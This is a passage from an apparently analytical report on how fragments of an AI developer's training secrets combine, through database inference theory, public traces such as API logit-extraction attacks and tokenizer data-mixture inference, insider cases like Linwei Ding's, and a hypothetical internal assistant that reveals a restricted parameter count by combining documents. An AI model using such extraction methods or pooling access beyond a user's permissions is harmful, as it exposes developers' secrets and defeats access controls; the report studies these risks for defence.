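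Records can also be matched by details other than a name. Thomas Garvey, Teresa Lunt and Mark Stickel describe a personnel database in the workshop volume *Research Directions in Database Security IV* (Burns, ed., 1993). Names and salaries are each unclassified, but who earns which salary is secret. The designer puts names in one table and salaries in another, numbers each table separately, and keeps the list that matches the numbers in a third, secret table. This works as long as the two open tables share no other information. If someone later added start dates to both, anyone could find the salary of an employee who was the only one to start on a given day.

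Dates could cause the same problem at Dunmore. If the job log and the experiment list both record when a run began, a reader can match the anonymous run in A to a name in E. The doubtful assumption in the parameter calculation then becomes almost certain.

### Elimination

Some facts rule out possible answers without revealing the correct one. Sushil Jajodia, in Burns's volume, imagines a database with an unclassified number A and a secret number B, where users know that A + B is always below 20. A user who sees that A is 15 can infer that B is less than 5. How much this matters depends on how many possibilities remain. In another of Jajodia's examples, the amount of fuel loaded onto a plane helps narrow down its secret destination, but so many destinations need the same amount that the fuel figure is no serious threat.

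Training recipes involve many choices, so learning some of them can rule out most of the possible recipes. Suppose Dunmore's recipe consists of ten design choices, each with four equally likely options. There are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible recipes. Information theorists measure this uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. A four-way choice takes two bits to settle, so the whole recipe takes 20. If a rival learns eight of the choices, 16 recipes and four bits of uncertainty remain.

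Each of the eight facts contributes two bits, whatever order they arrive in, so each divides the number of candidate recipes, and the work of testing them all, by four. The first fact removes 786,432 recipes and the eighth removes only 48. Yet the eighth may be the one that matters to a rival who can test only 20 recipes, because it cuts the candidates from 64 to 16. Nobody can tell how much a single fact would help without knowing what the rival has already settled.

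Most fragments only narrow a choice. The job posting, fragment D, mentions a staged data curriculum. If the posting concerns the flagship, and one of the four options for ordering the data is a single fixed mixture, D rules that option out. This contributes about 0.4 bits and leaves 786,432 possible recipes.

Assuming equal odds also overstates the rival's uncertainty, because an experienced engineer starts with strong expectations. If public practice makes one of four options 90 per cent likely and the other three equally unlikely, a file confirming that Dunmore chose the likely option provides only 0.15 bits. A file showing which of the other three it chose provides about 4.9 bits. Evidence of an unusual choice therefore reveals much more than evidence of a routine one, even if the two files look alike.

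Assuming exhaustive search also overstates the work involved, since nobody designs a model by testing a million recipes. If the ten choices don't affect each other, a rival can start from a baseline and try the three alternatives for each choice, which takes 31 runs. Knowing eight of the choices reduces that to seven runs, a factor of about four, compared with a factor of 65,536 under exhaustive search.

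The tests can be small, too. Meta chose the size of its largest Llama 3 model with experiments that each used at most 10²² operations, less than a three-thousandth of the compute used to train the final model. The experiments also showed that performance barely changes when the balance of parameters and tokens is slightly off, so a rival needs only an approximate balance.

But design choices do affect each other. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a mask that stops the model from connecting separate documents that share a training sequence. The mask made little difference in standard training but was important in later training on very long sequences. Someone who tested it only at the ordinary length would have discarded it. The peak learning rate, which controls how far each step adjusts the weights, also fell from 3 × 10⁻⁴ in the smallest model to 8 × 10⁻⁵ in the largest. Finding a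 recipe probably takes between 31 and a million runs, and much closer to 31.

### Accumulation

Each of the Atomic Energy Commission's shipping records was too minor to matter alone, but together they revealed new information. Similarly, a line of Dunmore's job log describes only one run, but someone with a year of lines can see how much computing power went into training, how fast the runs grew, and when researchers moved from testing to something large.

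The experiment list reveals information in much the same way. Suppose the Juniper entries continue until the flagship's main run begins, while the Saltmarsh entries stop after two. A reader can guess that the team kept Juniper and dropped Saltmarsh. Part of the evidence is the absence of later Saltmarsh entries, and nobody can assign a sensitivity label to entries that don't exist.

Accumulation still works when some records are missing, unlike arithmetic, which fails if it lacks one input. A log with 990 of its 1,000 lines gives nearly the same total as the complete log, and a random tenth of the lines may be enough to show a trend. A different group of records may also reveal the same secret. In *NCSC Technical Report 005*, a survey for the US National Computer Security Center, Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues discuss a list of Army units that is classified as a whole. If the aim is to hide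 the Army's fighting strength, the combat units on the list reveal it directly. A reader who can't see the combat units might still estimate that strength from the communications units.

The same survey helps explain the National Archives' puzzling example, in which one outage report is unclassified but two together are Secret. Ashby and colleagues suppose that an adversary who knows about every failed circuit in a network may find that the network temporarily depends on a single connection, and attack that connection. The handbook left out this added factor. It doesn't justify a threshold of two, though, because Ashby and colleagues also say that knowing about one or two outages would not support an effective attack.

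At the 1991 workshop recorded in Burns's volume, Victoria Ashby reported finding Army systems that treated more than five records together as secret and five or fewer as unclassified. Some participants objected that the information needing protection was whatever a reader could infer from the records. A threshold may still be the only rule software can apply, but whoever sets it has to know first what the records would reveal together.

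### When the whole exceeds the sum

Information theory gives a precise test for whether two facts reveal more together than they do separately. Let S be the secret and let X and Y be two items. The mutual information I(S;X) is the average number of bits by which learning X reduces uncertainty about S. The pair reveals more than the sum of its parts when

I(S;X,Y) > I(S;X) + I(S;Y)

The surplus is called synergy. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, illustrate it with the exclusive-or function. Let X and Y be the results of two fair coin tosses, and let S be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Someone who sees only X or only Y still has even odds on S, but someone who sees both knows S. The left-hand side of the inequality is one bit and the right-hand side is zero. *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity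 Lattices* (2018), which measures the components differently, also attributes the whole bit to the pair.

Exclusive-or is a counterexample to Quist's claim that harmless items must be harmless together, at least where the harm comes from learning S. A reader learns nothing about S from X or Y alone, yet protecting either one would prevent the disclosure. Fragments E and F are close to this case if they share the name Juniper. A reader with only one of them learns little about whether Dunmore tried the published optimiser on its flagship.

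Redundant facts are the opposite case. If X and Y are both copies of S, each provides one bit, and together they still provide one bit. Quist's *Classification of Compilations of Information* gives the example of 100 codes that all open the same classified computer system. Losing all of them would do little more damage than losing one, so the paper would not count them as 100 separate items. Fragment B is partly redundant because public knowledge about normal utilisation already covers much of what it reveals.

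Many pairs contain both synergy and redundancy, and the inequality can then miss the synergy. Williams and Beer show that the joint information minus the two separate amounts equals the synergy minus the redundancy, so passing the test proves that there is synergy, but failing it doesn't rule synergy out. One of their examples can be applied to a model trained with one of three equally likely optimisers. One file shows whether it is the second, and another shows whether it is the third. Each file provides about 0.92 bits. Together they provide 1.58 bits, which is enough to identify the optimiser but less than the 1.84 bits the separate amounts add up to. The pair therefore fails the test, although Williams and Beer's method finds a third of a bit of synergy in it.

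Combining facts can also be dangerous without synergy. If Dunmore's design choices are independent, the eight settled ones provide two bits each and no extra information together, but they still reduce a million candidates to 16. A reviewer who looked only for combinations that reveal more than the sum of their parts would miss this one.

### Inference and aggregation in databases

Computer scientists studied these problems in the 1980s and 1990s for multilevel databases, which hold information at several classification levels and serve users with different clearances. They distinguished inference, in which users deduce higher-level information from the lower-level data they are allowed to see, from aggregation, in which a collection is more sensitive than any of its elements. Ashby and colleagues explain that inference is a vulnerability, and that a rule classifying an aggregate is often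 an attempt to reduce that vulnerability.

In 1987 Dorothy Denning divided aggregation into two classes. Data association concerns links between different kinds of data, such as names and salaries. Cardinal aggregation concerns the quantity of one kind of data. The usual example, which Teresa Lunt discussed in 1989, is an intelligence agency's telephone book, where each entry is unclassified but the whole book is classified. These classes match the associations and compilations in Quist's chapters, and the database researchers reached conclusions similar to his. They could protect a sensitive link by storing it in a separate table, as in the personnel database. They found no general remedy for quantity, and some considered rules that classify data by quantity fundamentally unsound.

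Denning also worked with Matthew Morgenstern on a measure of inference, which is the share of the original uncertainty about one item that knowing another removes. It runs from 0, when the known item reveals nothing about the other, to 1, when it reveals everything. For the rival who has settled eight of Dunmore's ten design choices, the score is 16 bits out of 20, or 0.8.

Denning and Morgenstern themselves pointed out two serious drawbacks of the measure. The remaining uncertainty is difficult or impossible to measure, because it depends on what the reader knows. The measure also leaves out the work needed to deduce the information. Someone with unlimited time could read most encrypted messages by trying every key, so the measure counts those messages as disclosed even though the search is infeasible in practice. The score of 0.8 likewise doesn't show whether testing the last 16 recipes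 would take a week or a year.

Garvey, Lunt and Stickel tried to account for what a reader must add to the accessible data to infer a secret. In a logical channel, the secret follows strictly from the data. In an abductive channel, it follows if the reader makes certain assumptions. In a probabilistic channel, the reader is likely enough to know the missing facts that the risk exceeds an acceptable limit. They proposed giving a score to each assumption and each step of reasoning, with lower scores for assumptions the reader probably already knows to be true. A higher total means the secret is safer.

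The estimate of Dunmore's parameter count depends on an abductive channel, since the reader must assume which run the log describes and which number format it used. An engineer at a rival laboratory could make those assumptions easily, but almost anyone else would find them difficult. This lends some support to Quist's advice to imagine a highly qualified reader.

To keep the problem manageable, Denning and others often assumed that everything used in an inference was already in the database. Ashby and colleagues accept that real adversaries also use specialist knowledge and common sense, and conclude that the inference problem has no general solution. In Dunmore's case, the chip's peak speed, the factor of six and the normal range of utilisation all come from public sources, and a search of Dunmore's own files might find none of them.

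## What outsiders can infer from public traces

An outsider has only the job posting and the published abstract, not Dunmore's logs or slides. But a company that sells access to a model also leaves traces when it answers customers' queries, sets prices, credits its researchers and applies for permission to build data centres. From these, outsiders can learn a good deal about what the company is building and roughly how big its models are, but much less about how it trains them.

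### Job postings

*What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, analysed the open roles at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026. Few of these roles had much to do with training. Research accounted for 12 per cent of the openings at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI. Over the previous year, sales and related roles had grown from 17 to 31 per cent of openings at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 per cent at OpenAI.

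Denain and Hutcheson's most detailed inference is about a consumer device for which OpenAI had 15 open roles. They combined three of the postings. One, for a "Camera ISP Software Engineer", described imaging systems for a battery-powered portable device. Another, for a research engineer, involved running transformer models on the device itself. The third, for an operating systems engineer, mentioned custom silicon, meaning specially designed chips. They concluded that these postings together suggest a portable device with a camera that runs AI models on its own AI chip. Two hardware and operations roles in Singapore suggested that OpenAI was also moving towards manufacturing.

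The first of the three postings alone reveals the camera, the battery and the portability, so a reviewer who checked it before release could have caught half the description. The other two add the local model and the chip, if all three roles concern the same device. The chip is the least certain part, because OpenAI has also advertised for a technical lead in its Consumer Devices group to "evaluate and select silicon platforms" for running its models on devices, which suggests it might use another company's chip.

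Other postings pointed to products in the same way. Nine robotics roles at DeepMind suggested a humanoid robot with dexterous hands, and two more concerned extended-reality glasses. OpenAI had seven robotics roles. It also had 21 roles related to developing its own chips, about 3 per cent of its listings, while Anthropic had no such chip roles. OpenAI's chip programme is no secret, since the company names an effort called Jalapeño in its *Technical Program Manager, Custom Silicon Development* posting, but the count gives some idea of how hard OpenAI was recruiting for it.

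The postings showed less about training methods. Anthropic was hiring for work on reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks where a model practises and earns rewards. Its Environment Scaling team builds environments and manages outside vendors, and its Universes team builds very realistic settings for training agents on long tasks. OpenAI was hiring for a Synthetic RL team, which works on training with self-play, simulators and synthetic feedback. xAI advertised 27 human data roles, which suggests that it keeps data labelling in-house.

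A rival can tell from this that Anthropic considers long simulated tasks worth several teams' time, but not what the tasks contain, how Anthropic scores them or how much of its computing power they use. Dunmore's posting about a staged data curriculum (fragment D) has the same limitation.

Denain and Hutcheson caution that job postings describe the people a company wants to hire rather than its current staff. A team with 20 openings may be large and growing, or may not exist yet. One listing may lead to ten hires or none. They also found it hard to tell whether a role on an existing product would extend an old feature or create a new one. Missing postings can also mislead. DeepMind advertises few sales roles because Google's own sales organisation distributes its models. The companies without openings for data labellers still use human labelling at scale, but tend to outsource it or hire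 less visibly.

### Papers and author lists

A technical paper can reveal more about training than any other public source, if the company chooses to disclose the details. Meta's paper on Llama 3 gives the model's size, token count, hardware utilisation and learning rates. Other developers' papers omit these details. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) quotes OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which omits the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. Google's paper on PaLM 2 omits the model's size and architecture.

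The GPT-4 report lists its contributors by team, with separate groups for data, distributed training infrastructure, and optimisation and architecture. A reader can look up what those people published before they joined the project and guess which ideas they brought with them.

At Dunmore, such a list could serve the same purpose as the codename shared by fragments E and F. If the flagship's announcement credits the inventors of the new optimiser with work on the main training run, a reader has some reason to think that Dunmore used the optimiser, even without seeing the experiment list. The evidence is weak, though, because researchers often work on things they have never published about, and a credit doesn't show which of someone's ideas survived testing.

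### Model outputs

Someone who collects enough of a language model's output scores can work out the model's width, also called its hidden dimension. For each token it produces, the model first computes a list of numbers called a hidden state, whose length is the width. Its last layer then converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, whereas the widths of the original Llama models run from 4,096 to 8,192. Since a few thousand numbers determine 100,000 scores, the scores can't all vary independently, and the number of independent numbers behind them is the width.

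With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues measured the widths of five of its models through the ordinary paid interface. The widths of ada and babbage were 1,024 and 2,048. For less than $20, they also recovered the whole last layer of both models, apart from a mathematical transformation that the outputs cannot reveal. Finding the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed all five widths. It let them publish the widths of the older models, which it had retired, but asked them to withhold those of GPT-3.5.

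The method relied on two features of the interface. One showed customers the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and the other let them make chosen tokens more or less likely. Both features have legitimate uses, but the attack was ten times cheaper with both, so Carlini and colleagues suggested that providers might allow each one separately but forbid queries that combined them. OpenAI had already done something similar with a different pair of features in 2023. The second feature alone was enough for a slower and more expensive attack, so the two are not quite a revealing set.

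OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers now reveal only the probability of the token the model produced and no longer let customers adjust token probabilities. The paper examines what an outsider could still learn from that one probability and the model's response time.

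The researchers tested 32 open models with up to 30 billion parameters, whose true dimensions they could check. Their estimates of width were off by 23 per cent on average, and exactly right for four models. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, their estimates of depth (the number of layers) and of total parameters were off by about 53 per cent. The providers' changes therefore made the estimates much less precise and much more expensive. The new method costs 12 to 190 times as much as the earlier attack. It typically needs about 400 billion tokens per model, which would cost $400,000 at $1 per million tokens. The timing estimates also require some knowledge of the hardware and software that serve the model, which an outsider would have to guess for a closed model.

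Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack beyond the last layer. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) goes a little further by showing that the shape of the recovered hidden states can expose a narrow layer underneath. These findings concern architecture, which is only part of a training recipe. A model's width reveals nothing about its training data, the order of that data or the optimiser.

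Outsiders can also estimate a model's size by asking it factual questions. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, reasoned that a model can work out the answer to a maths problem but has to memorise the founding year of an obscure museum, and that memorised facts take up parameters. Li tested 93 open models of known size on 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, and found that scores rose by about 16 percentage points with every tenfold increase in parameters. Li then used this relationship to estimate the size of closed models from their scores, and put GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90 per cent range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) also uses only text outputs, but tests how well a model has memorised popular texts.

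Training choices unrelated to size can distort these estimates. Li's estimates for Claude Opus fall from about 1.3 trillion parameters in version 4.6 to 236 billion in version 4.8, but Li attributes the drop to later versions refusing to answer more often, not to smaller models. One open model with 70 billion parameters was estimated to have 490 billion.

Still, an estimate accurate to within a factor of three is enough for some purposes. A customer with Li's questions could tell a 50-billion-parameter flagship from a 500-billion-parameter one without any of Dunmore's internal files, at least if the flagship uses all its parameters for every token. Protecting fragments A and C would then mainly keep the more precise figure secret.

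Li's method also provides some evidence about training from the mistakes that models share. Two models trained separately almost never invent the same wrong answer to an obscure question. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro did so on 56 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, which suggests that they share underlying weights. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did so on eight of nine, and Anthropic has described 4.1 as a post-training update. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, successive versions gave the same wrong answer on less than 10 per cent. Li infers that OpenAI either trained new models or changed the base substantially.

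The same comparison works between companies. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 shared between 36 and 50 per cent of its wrong answers with each of four other developers' models, which would be consistent with training on a mixture of other models' outputs. But each comparison within a model family rests on between 7 and 71 shared failures, and outsiders cannot check the conclusions for closed models. Even a correct conclusion would not reveal what a company changed when it retrained its model.

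### Prices and speed

A larger model costs more to run and usually produces text more slowly, so outsiders can estimate its size from its price and speed. Li puts the uncertainty at a factor of two or more, because the estimate depends on the generation of chips, how many requests the provider processes together, and the software it uses. The price also reflects whatever profit or loss the provider accepts.

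In a mixture-of-experts model, speed depends mostly on the number of parameters active for each token, while factual knowledge depends on the total number. In Li's tests, the total explained 67 per cent of the variation in scores among such models, compared with 41 per cent for the active parameters. An outsider who estimated the active number from speed and the total from factual knowledge could therefore work out roughly what share of its parameters a model uses for each token, a design choice that neither estimate reveals alone.

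The errors also multiply. If one estimate may be off by a factor of two and the other by a factor of three, their ratio may be off by a factor of six. A model that appeared to use a sixth of its parameters for each token might use all of them.

### Tokenizers

A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens before a model reads it. Companies often publish theirs, even for closed models, so that customers can estimate what a query will cost. The usual method of building one, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes and merges the most common neighbouring pair in a sample of text, then the next most common, tens of thousands of times. The finished tokenizer contains the list of merges in order.

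In *Data Mixture Inference*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed that the order of a tokenizer's merges reveals what was in the text sample used to train it. For example, the 52nd merge in GPT-4o's tokenizer joins a semicolon to a line break, a pair common in code and rare in prose. They calculated which mixture of languages, code and other sources would best explain the whole order. When they tested the method on tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures, its errors were between a hundred and a million times smaller than those of random guesses.

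"Data Mixture Inference Attack: BPE Tokenizers Reveal Training Data Compositions" uses a tokenizer's ordered list of merges to estimate the mix of data it was trained on. It estimates that code made up 63 per cent of the training data for GPT-3.5's tokenizer and 57.5 per cent for the tokenizer of the first two generations of Claude. The estimated share of non-English text rose from 3 per cent for GPT-3.5's tokenizer to 39 per cent for GPT-4o's. The paper also reports that Meta built Llama 3's tokenizer by taking GPT-3.5's 100,000 merges and adding 27,744, mostly for languages other than English.

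These proportions describe the tokenizer's sample, and a developer can train the model on different data. For Meta's original Llama, Hayase and colleagues inferred that books made up 23.1 per cent of the tokenizer's sample, while Meta reported 4.5 per cent for the model's training data. They suspect that Meta built the tokenizer from a different mixture, perhaps because books use more standard vocabulary than web pages. If a developer doesn't publish its data mixture, outsiders can't tell whether it matches the tokenizer's sample.

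The method also needs sample text that resembles the developer's. When Hayase and colleagues used Wikipedia to analyse tokenizers trained on general web pages, their error grew more than ten-thousandfold, though it was still much smaller than that of random guessing. A tokenizer also doesn't show the order in which the model saw its data, so an outsider might learn how much code was in Dunmore's sample but not whether the staged curriculum put the code first or last.

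A company can prevent this kind of inference by keeping its tokenizer private, though this is somewhat inconvenient for customers. Anthropic was already keeping Claude 3's tokenizer private when Hayase and colleagues published their work, although nothing suggests that it was worried about such inference.

### Court and planning filings

Lawsuits can force a company to disclose information it would not otherwise publish. Copyright suits mostly produce facts about where training data came from. The ruling in *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), a suit by a group of authors, describes how Meta downloaded books from online libraries of pirated copies to train its Llama models. Because companies can ask courts to seal commercially sensitive details, the public record tends to contain the facts in dispute but few of the training settings an engineer would want.

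Outsiders can use planning applications and requests for grid connections to estimate how many chips a site could hold. If each of Dunmore's accelerators draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, 20,000 of them need about 28 megawatts. An outsider who finds a permit for 28 megawatts can work backwards to the chip count in fragment A. That count is only an upper limit on the number of chips Dunmore uses for training, because the site may be half empty, may serve customers instead of training models, or may house another company's chips.

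Suppose an outsider combines this with other public traces. They get the right chip count from a permit, correctly guess a run of 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation, and use Li's method to estimate the number of parameters. Dividing the operations by six times the parameters gives the number of training tokens, which is the secret in fragment C and is listed on Dunmore's slide as 24 trillion. But a factor-of-three error in the parameter estimate causes an equally large error in the token estimate, so the outsider's answer could be anywhere from 8 to 72 trillion, even if every other guess is exactly right.

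### Rebuilding o1 from public hints

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a reasoning model (one that works through a long chain of intermediate steps before answering). Researchers elsewhere immediately tried to infer how OpenAI had trained it.

Outsiders had little public information about how OpenAI trained o1. OpenAI disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, and that the model kept improving with more of this training and with more time to think. It also published eight examples of the model's reasoning. Apart from these examples, it hid the reasoning from users, but *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) points out that it told them how many tokens the hidden reasoning contained.

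Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *O1 Replication Journey*, began with the eight examples. They counted tokens and lines and found that o1 wrote more on harder problems. They searched for keywords and took "wait" and "alternatively" as signs that the model was reconsidering. They also asked two doctoral students in mathematics to map its reasoning step by step.

From this they developed a hypothesis they called journey learning. Most training examples show a direct path from a problem to its solution. Qin and colleagues thought o1 had learned from examples that also included wrong turns and recoveries from them. They explored four ways to produce such examples: searching a tree of possible steps, letting a model choose when to backtrack, having one model criticise another, and recording how people solve problems. A small model trained on only 327 such examples beat one trained on direct solutions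 by about 8 per cent on a standard set of maths problems.

"O1 Replication Journey" describes journey learning as the most crucial part of o1's technology that the team had decoded, but it also acknowledges that the team lacked the evidence to verify its hypotheses about how o1's long reasoning works. The experiment shows that the method helps a small model, but not that OpenAI used it.

Others made more specific guesses. *A Systematic Assessment of OpenAI o1-Preview for Higher Order Thinking in Education* (2024) suggested that OpenAI had used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, and had rewarded each step of the reasoning. In December, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2024) set out a full roadmap in *Scaling of Search and Learning*. They thought search was central, partly because it had worked for the Go-playing program AlphaGo. They guessed that OpenAI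 rewarded individual steps and searched among many possible solutions to create training data, and that the finished model revised a single line of reasoning as it went.

A month later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model of comparable ability, and a paper describing its training methods. Outsiders can use the paper to check which of the guessed methods were necessary for a model like o1.

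| Guess about o1 | Who made it | What DeepSeek did with R1 | What outsiders know about o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI rewarded each reasoning step | Zeng and colleagues; *A Systematic Assessment of OpenAI o1-Preview for Higher Order Thinking in Education* | Tried this and gave it up; for reasoning tasks, mainly rewarded correct final answers | Unknown |
| OpenAI searched among possible solutions during training | Zeng and colleagues | Tried tree search and gave it up | Unknown |
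| The model revises one line of reasoning as it answers | Zeng and colleagues | R1 works this way | The eight published examples fit |
| OpenAI trained on examples containing mistakes and corrections | Qin and colleagues | Used a few thousand long worked examples for R1, but none for a companion model, R1-Zero, which learned to recheck its work anyway | Unknown |
| OpenAI used PPO | *A Systematic Assessment of OpenAI o1-Preview for Higher Order Thinking in Education* | Used a related algorithm | Unknown |

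The guess about how the model behaves when it answers held up best, and the published examples had more or less shown that behavior already. The guesses about rewards and search were wrong about what a reasoning model needs, because DeepSeek built R1 without either of the proposed methods. They may still be right about o1, since two companies can reach similar results by different methods and OpenAI's launch materials didn't discuss rewards or search in any detail.

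Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the concept of reasoning models as an example of an insight that outsiders easily notice and reverse-engineer. That is fair for the concept, since OpenAI revealed the most useful hint by announcing that reinforcement learning on long chains of thought worked. Its rivals then knew which experiments were worth running. The details of OpenAI's recipe were much better protected. Three months of careful reading produced several plausible recipes for o1, but an outsider could not tell which of them, if any, was OpenAI's.

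## How fragments accumulate inside a developer and how AI tools combine them

Outsiders could guess how o1 was trained but could not check their guesses. Someone inside a developer can often check a guess about its methods, because everyday work leaves pieces of them in systems that hundreds of people can search. AI assistants now do some of that searching and can also combine what they find.

### Systems that collect fragments

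Parts of a highly restricted method usually turn up in low-tier systems because colleagues had to explain something to each other. An engineer at Dunmore might write in a chat channel that training became unstable at the start of the third data stage, so the team halved the learning rate. Anyone in the channel now knows that the curriculum has at least three stages and that the third is difficult. Wiki pages are often worse, because people write them for newcomers, who need to know what the codenames mean and whom to ask. An onboarding page could reproduce half of the codename key that Dunmore keeps elsewhere.

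An experiment tracker automatically links information about each run, typically in a row with a name, an owner, a start date, settings and results. At Dunmore, the run number from fragment A, the utilisation from fragment B and the experiment name from fragment E could all appear in one row, so a reader wouldn't have to match them.

Drafts and backups preserve text that someone later removed. The published abstract in fragment F doesn't reveal whether Dunmore uses the optimiser in its flagship model, but a draft from three months earlier may include a paragraph about it that a manager deleted before publication. That paragraph is still in the document's version history and in every backup from those months. If Dunmore moves a wiki page to a higher tier, the copies already in the backup usually keep their old permissions.

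Labels also go out of date as fragments accumulate. A reviewer labels an item once, based on what else exists at the time. The job log in fragment A reveals little about the flagship's size until somebody presents the slide in fragment C, perhaps six months later. The log's label is then out of date, even though nobody changed the log or made a mistake in labeling it.

An attacker doesn't need to break into these systems if someone with access is willing to share what they know. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways of obtaining algorithmic insights. The experts they consulted rated human intelligence threats and exploiting weaknesses in a developer's staffing and procedures as highly feasible for attackers at all five levels of capability. Employees who accidentally reveal information in a casual conversation or a conference talk are among the main risks.

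### People and suppliers who hold many pieces

Some people collect fragments without trying. A contractor who maintains the computing cluster may spend three months with the data team and three with the optimiser team, and get access to both teams' files. Managers grant new access quickly because the contractor can't work without it. Removing old access is less urgent, since leaving it in place doesn't stop anyone's work. After a few years, an employee may be able to open more of the company's files than the head of any single team.

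A departing employee may remember which experiments failed and the reasons behind decisions that no document records. A new employer could learn a lot from them in conversation even if the employee took no files.

A supplier that works for several developers can hold fragments from each of them. Developers pay outside firms to write training examples, grade models' answers and build simulated tasks. The instructions they give these firms may show what a developer rewards and which skills it is trying to improve, and the dates and sizes of its orders show when its priorities changed. A supplier with four competing clients could see which methods all four have adopted and which only one is trying, a comparison that none of the clients has.

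The 2026 data breach at Mercor, which supplies AI developers with training data produced by human experts, shows that this is a practical risk. A breach at such a company can expose several developers at once, including those whose own systems are secure. It gives outsiders the opportunity to assemble a mosaic, but it doesn't prove that they did so. If they stole a grading guide that sets out how a client scores its model's answers, they simply took a sensitive document. A mosaic requires somebody to learn something new by combining, say, order dates and task titles from different projects.

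### Linwei Ding and the Google files

The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019, produced much more evidence of what one insider can collect. Ding worked on software that helps AI chips run efficiently in Google's data centres. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) accuses him of uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023, while he negotiated a job with one Chinese technology company and prepared to found another. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* puts the government's total at 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages.

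Ding copied text from Google's documents into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. Google logged certain data transfers, but according to the indictment, copying the text this way helped him avoid immediate detection. It would also leave behind any label attached to the original file.

According to the indictment, Google noticed a new upload in December 2023, and Ding told an investigator that he had only wanted evidence of his own work. After Google learned that he had presented himself as a start-up's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing, it searched his network history and found the earlier year of uploads.

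In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge threw out the espionage counts because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The judge upheld the theft convictions, which Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

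The indictment alleges that Google restricted the trade secrets to employees whose jobs related to them. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026), Ding's lawyers told the jury that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the documents, that some had no confidentiality notice, and that nobody seemed to understand the labelling system. The jury convicted Ding after hearing these arguments. But if they were even partly right, a good deal of Google's chip design was in the sort of widely readable system where fragments accumulate.

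One of Ding's lawyers said in her opening statement that the information he copied had little value by itself and compared it to "a single puzzle piece", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). This is a poor defence for someone who took more than a thousand documents, though it might work for someone who took one, because each document is worth more to a person who has many of the others.

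Prosecutors relied on 105 documents in seven categories, and the jurors had to mark which ones they considered stolen trade secrets. They didn't have to decide what the collection was worth as a whole. In a later motion, quoted in MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial* (2026), the defence counted 112 alleged trade secrets and said the jury had found 97 of them unproved. By that count 15 remained, so the convictions seem to rest on a small number of documents that were secret in their own right. The verdict doesn't show whether the rest were useful in combination.

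Ding's case therefore mainly involves the theft of items that were already sensitive. The categories in the indictment include instruction sets and internal specifications for Google's own AI chips, which any reviewer would consider sensitive. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", which suggests that Ding wasn't choosing documents for what they would reveal together, although prosecutors did argue that he uploaded more of them when investors asked for more technical detail. The files also concerned chips and data centres, not training methods.

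The case is better evidence of accumulation. One engineer's job gave him access to material that must have come from many teams, covering chip design, networking hardware and the software that coordinates thousands of chips. Government experts testified that the documents would let him "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer. The defence replied that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents.

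### Assistants that search for their users

A person with 14,000 pages would still need almost 12 working weeks to read them at two minutes a page. At about 700 tokens a page, a language model priced at $1 per million tokens could read them all for about $10.

Companies give AI assistants access to internal files so that employees don't have to search for things themselves. The risk depends on whose permissions the assistant uses. If it can open only what the user can open, it reveals nothing the user couldn't have found, but it may find things the user never would have, such as a two-year-old chat message in an obscure channel. Without the assistant, the user's time and curiosity limited how much of that access they used in practice.

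Now suppose the assistant has its own account with permission to search everything, and the company relies on it to decide what each user should see. A contractor who can read Dunmore's slides but not its job logs asks how large the flagship model is. The assistant finds the token count on the slide and the chip count in the log, supplies the public figures itself, and answers that the model has about 480 billion active parameters. The contractor has learned something from a log they could not open, without seeing any of its text.

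A filter that blocks answers quoting restricted documents would let this one through, because 480 billion doesn't appear in any document. The answer is also new and unlabeled, so if the contractor pastes it into a chat channel, it takes the channel's default tier, even though it contains the fact Dunmore wanted to protect. The next person who asks the assistant the same question may get the figure directly from the chat.

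### TOP-Bench and harmless tool results

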